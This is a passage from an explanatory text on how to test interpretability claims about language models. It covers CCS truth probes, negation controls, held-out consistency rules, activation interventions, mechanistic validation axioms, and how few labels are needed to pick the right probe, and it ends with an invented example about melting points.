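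The comparison is weaker evidence against trained autoencoders than these averages suggest. The causal-editing score of 0.73 comes from a decoder whose directions could move away from their random starting points, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. With a completely fixed decoder, the score was 0.57 to 0.62. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of the directions got a description score above 0.7. In every baseline, the part that was not frozen or constrained could still learn, and the language model contained real features to be found. The results show, as Korznikov and colleagues also conclude, that high scores are not enough to validate the directions in a dictionary, but they do not show that trained autoencoders find nothing.

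### Breaking the constraint on purpose

If a probe responds to negation, removing the negation should change its readings. Sadiekh and colleagues tested this in November 2025 on 16 language models with up to nine billion parameters. They paired harmful claims, such as "Women are not suited for leadership roles", with safe ones, such as "Women excel in leadership roles", and added "Yes" or "No" to each. A CCS probe gave four readings per pair: s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe claim with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one.

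They combined the readings into two measures. The contradiction index is

CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻,

which is high when the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. Polar consistency is

PC = ½ [(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻).

Agreeing with the safe claim should get the same reading as rejecting the harmful one, so the bracket should be close to zero. The sign factors make PC negative if the probe prefers the safe claim with one ending and the harmful claim with the other. The first three rows below are examples from Sadiekh and colleagues:

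| Probe | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe claim | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful claim | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Gives 0.5 to everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Neither measure shows which claim the probe accepts, and a useless probe gets a perfect PC, so the two have to be read together and alongside accuracy.

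As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt". In models with at least two billion parameters, this changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average. Switching between negated and reworded pairs changed PC by only 0.030 and CI by only 0.073. They conclude that the measures respond to meaning rather than surface patterns.

That conclusion goes too far, because a probe that detects the word "not" would give the same result. Suppose it gives 1 to texts that end in "Yes" without containing "not", and to texts that end in "No" and do contain it. If only the harmful claim contains "not", the four readings are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and CI is 0. After the replacement they are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and CI rises to 1. The control rules out features that do not depend on the negation word, such as sentence length, but it can't show whether the probe detects the word or its meaning.

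The balance of the dataset is better evidence against a word detector. "Not" appears in 53% of the harmful claims and 48% of the safe ones, so a detector for that word would classify only about 53% of claims correctly. The researchers kept only results with an accuracy of at least 62.5%, which would exclude such a detector, but that filter requires labels.

The exceptions included a version of DeBERTa fine-tuned to detect hate speech, which separated the claims in nearly the same way with "ttt" as with "not". Its probe may have relied on other differences in wording, since many pairs, like the one about leadership, differ in more than the negation. Other markers had unpredictable effects on PC and CI in small models, but accuracy fell whenever it had started above the threshold.

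### Testing a rule that training did not use

The contradiction index also tests a held-out constraint, a rule that a probe should obey but was not trained on. The CCS loss compares the two endings of a single claim but never compares the claim with its negation, so a probe that answers yes to every claim beginning with "C" can have a perfect CCS loss. But that probe accepts both "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals", so its contradiction index is 1. The test rules out any property that a claim shares with its negation, including the topic and an added word such as "Banana".

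A held-out rule is useful only if it doesn't follow from the rules used in training. For example, "Lyon is in France or Tokyo is in Japan" is the negation of "Lyon is not in France and Tokyo is not in Japan". A probe trained to obey the rules for "not" and "and" on these sentences will also obey the rule for "or", so testing that rule adds no evidence. Mutual exclusivity doesn't follow from negation, so testing it can reveal that a probe only detects the word "not".

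A failure may only mean that a probe trained on short sentences is unreliable on long ones. If the short sentences have labels, a researcher can train a second probe with those labels and give it the same held-out test. If both probes fail, the cause may be the new sentences or the model.

### Changing the feature

A feature can pass every test so far without the model using it. Changing the activations and watching the model's behaviour can show whether the model uses the feature, as with the edits to Othello-GPT's representation of the board. Equally large changes along random directions are a useful comparison, because any large enough change may disrupt a model.

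If changing a feature changes a model's answers, that shows the model uses the feature, but not what the feature means. Suppose a model answers questions according to what most people believe. Increasing its "popular belief" feature switches its answers from no to yes, just as it would if the feature represented truth. To distinguish the two, we could ask a question that they should affect differently, such as what a survey would find. Increasing popular belief should change the predicted survey result, while increasing truth should mostly not affect it. Such a question may be hard to find if the model is simulating a consistent person, whose beliefs could guide everything it says.

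A change that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the part that was changed may have a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a network copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either contains a 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, because B is enough, so A looks unused. An explanation that mentions only A, or only B, predicts every output correctly. We can discover that both play a role by setting each in turn to 1 when the input is 0, which changes the output to 1. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which changes will reveal a backup.

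An intervention can fail for a geometric reason as well. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction that best separates true from false statements from the direction along which an activation has to move for the model to treat a statement differently. Suppose truth moves an activation along (1, 0), and some other feature moves it along (1, 1). A probe that ignores the other feature needs weights in the direction (1, −1). But

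(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 1),

so adding the probe's weights to the activation raises truth by two units and also lowers the other feature by one. The probe may read truth perfectly and still be the wrong tool for changing it.

### Checking every step of a mechanism

When someone claims to know the entire procedure a network follows, we can check each step. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out axioms that such an explanation should satisfy. The explanation is a program that works on readable symbols. One set of functions translates the network's activations into symbols, much as probes do, and another translates symbols back into activations. Four of the axioms can be tested on unlabelled inputs:

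| Axiom | What must match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's state after each step, and the state of the program run from the start |
| Component equivalence | The network's state after one step, and the result of applying the program's step to the network's previous state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's normal output, and its output when the program replaces all the steps so far |
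| Component replaceability | The network's normal output, and its output when the program replaces one step |

The researchers count how often each match fails and report a 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate. Small errors can add up over a long program, so testing single steps is not enough.

Researchers trained a small network on 2-SAT, a logic puzzle. Each clause joins two variables or their negations with "or", as in "x or not y", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The network was 99.76% accurate on puzzles with ten clauses and up to five variables. According to the proposed explanation, its first block turns the text into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 neurons respond to whether particular choices of values make every clause true, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

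The clauses read from the first block matched the program on every test puzzle, ignoring the order within each clause. For the 34 neurons, the researchers compared a detailed description with a simpler one. The detailed description gave the wrong pattern of activity on at most 18% of puzzles, and the simple one on at most 31%. But when they inserted each description into the network, the detailed one changed the answer on up to 1.3% of puzzles and the simple one on only 0.3%, so checking only the outputs would have favored the description that matched the neurons' activity less well.

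The second case was a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. An explanation published in 2023 holds that the network turns the numbers into waves and combines them with trigonometric identities. Palumbo and colleagues found that this explanation matched the network perfectly on their test inputs, but only when they treated intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the values in the second step to one decimal place, almost nothing matched. The explanation therefore describes what matters for the answer, but not everything the network computes.

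These axioms rule out explanations that reach the right output by the wrong steps. They become ineffective if the translations can be arbitrarily complicated, the problem Sutter and colleagues identified for a related test. They also require a complete program, and nobody can write one that describes how a large language model decides whether a sentence is true.

### How many labels does it take?

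One label is enough to distinguish a perfect truth probe from its reversal. With K candidates, the most useful question to label is one that splits them evenly between yes and no. Its label rules out half of them, so m such labels leave K/2ᵐ candidates. Narrowing them to one therefore takes about log₂ K labels, or three labels for eight candidates.

The researcher can choose which questions to label by finding where the candidates disagree, which requires no labels. This saves a lot of effort when the candidates nearly always agree. If two candidates differ on 2% of questions, a label for a random question separates them only one time in 50.

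Real probes make mistakes, so choosing between them takes more labels. Schouten and Bloem's two leading directions on COPA, a dataset of causes and effects, were for pleasantness and plausibility. The pleasantness direction picked the plausible option 53% of the time, and the plausibility direction 70%. If their errors are independent, the better direction is right on about 67% of the questions where they disagree. One label from those questions would therefore identify it about two times out of three, and a majority of 21 labels about 95% of the time. Training a probe normally takes far more than 21 labels, but this method works only if the right feature is among the candidates.

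### When nobody can supply the labels

Labels for easy questions do not always help with hard ones. They cannot separate a feature for what is true from one for what experts believe, because the two match wherever the experts are right.

For forecasts, it may be enough to wait for the outcome. In other cases, we can honestly report only the whole set of surviving candidates, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. That set can still be useful, because if every candidate classifies a statement as false, we don't need to know which candidate is truth, as long as one of them is.

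Researchers can also test a method on artificial data for which they know the correct answer. Korznikov and colleagues built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four types of sparse autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of the directions, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth found 43%. A method that fails this test deserves little trust on real activations, but one that passes can be expected to work on them only if they resemble the artificial ones.

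### One claim from start to finish

In this invented example, a laboratory has designed 300 new materials and wants to know which will melt at the highest temperatures. A researcher asks a language model questions of the form "Does X melt at a higher temperature than Y?", fits a CCS probe to the versions answered "Yes" and "No", and claims that the probe reads the model's knowledge of melting points.

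The readings for the two endings sum to nearly one on new pairs of materials. The researcher repeats the search on 99 copies of the network with random layers and trained embeddings. None of the copies does as well, so p = 1/100. The result probably depends on something the layers learned, but that could be a shortcut.

Next, the researcher replaces "higher" with "ttt", and the readings move close to 0.5. This is evidence against the possibility that the probe compares the names regardless of the question. It does not rule out shortcuts the model might use to answer questions about melting, such as choosing the heavier substance.

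The answers also satisfy the held-out rules. They reverse when X and Y swap places, so they don't just reflect a preference for whichever name comes first, and they are transitive. But comparisons of weight, boiling point or even name length would also be transitive.

The researcher then pushes the activation towards "yes". The model answers that X melts at the higher temperature and recommends it for lining a furnace. Random pushes of the same size have no effect, which shows that the model uses the feature. But a model that estimated melting points from weight would behave in the same way. The axioms can't distinguish the two cases, because nobody has a complete program for how the model answers.

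Four candidates remain, and each could be reversed, which makes eight. Three labels for familiar substances are enough:

| Is X higher than Y? | Melting point | Boiling point | Weight | Length of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt, iodine | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gallium, iodine | no | yes | no | yes |
| Tungsten, iron | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The probe outputs yes, no and yes. Only the melting point, the right way round, gives that pattern. In practice the researcher would use more than three questions, in case one of the outputs was wrong.

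The remaining alternative explanation is that the probe reads the melting points chemists would expect rather than the real ones. The two are the same for salt, iodine and tungsten but can differ for the 300 new materials. To tell which one the probe reads, the laboratory would have to find a material for which the probe and the chemists disagree, make it and melt it.
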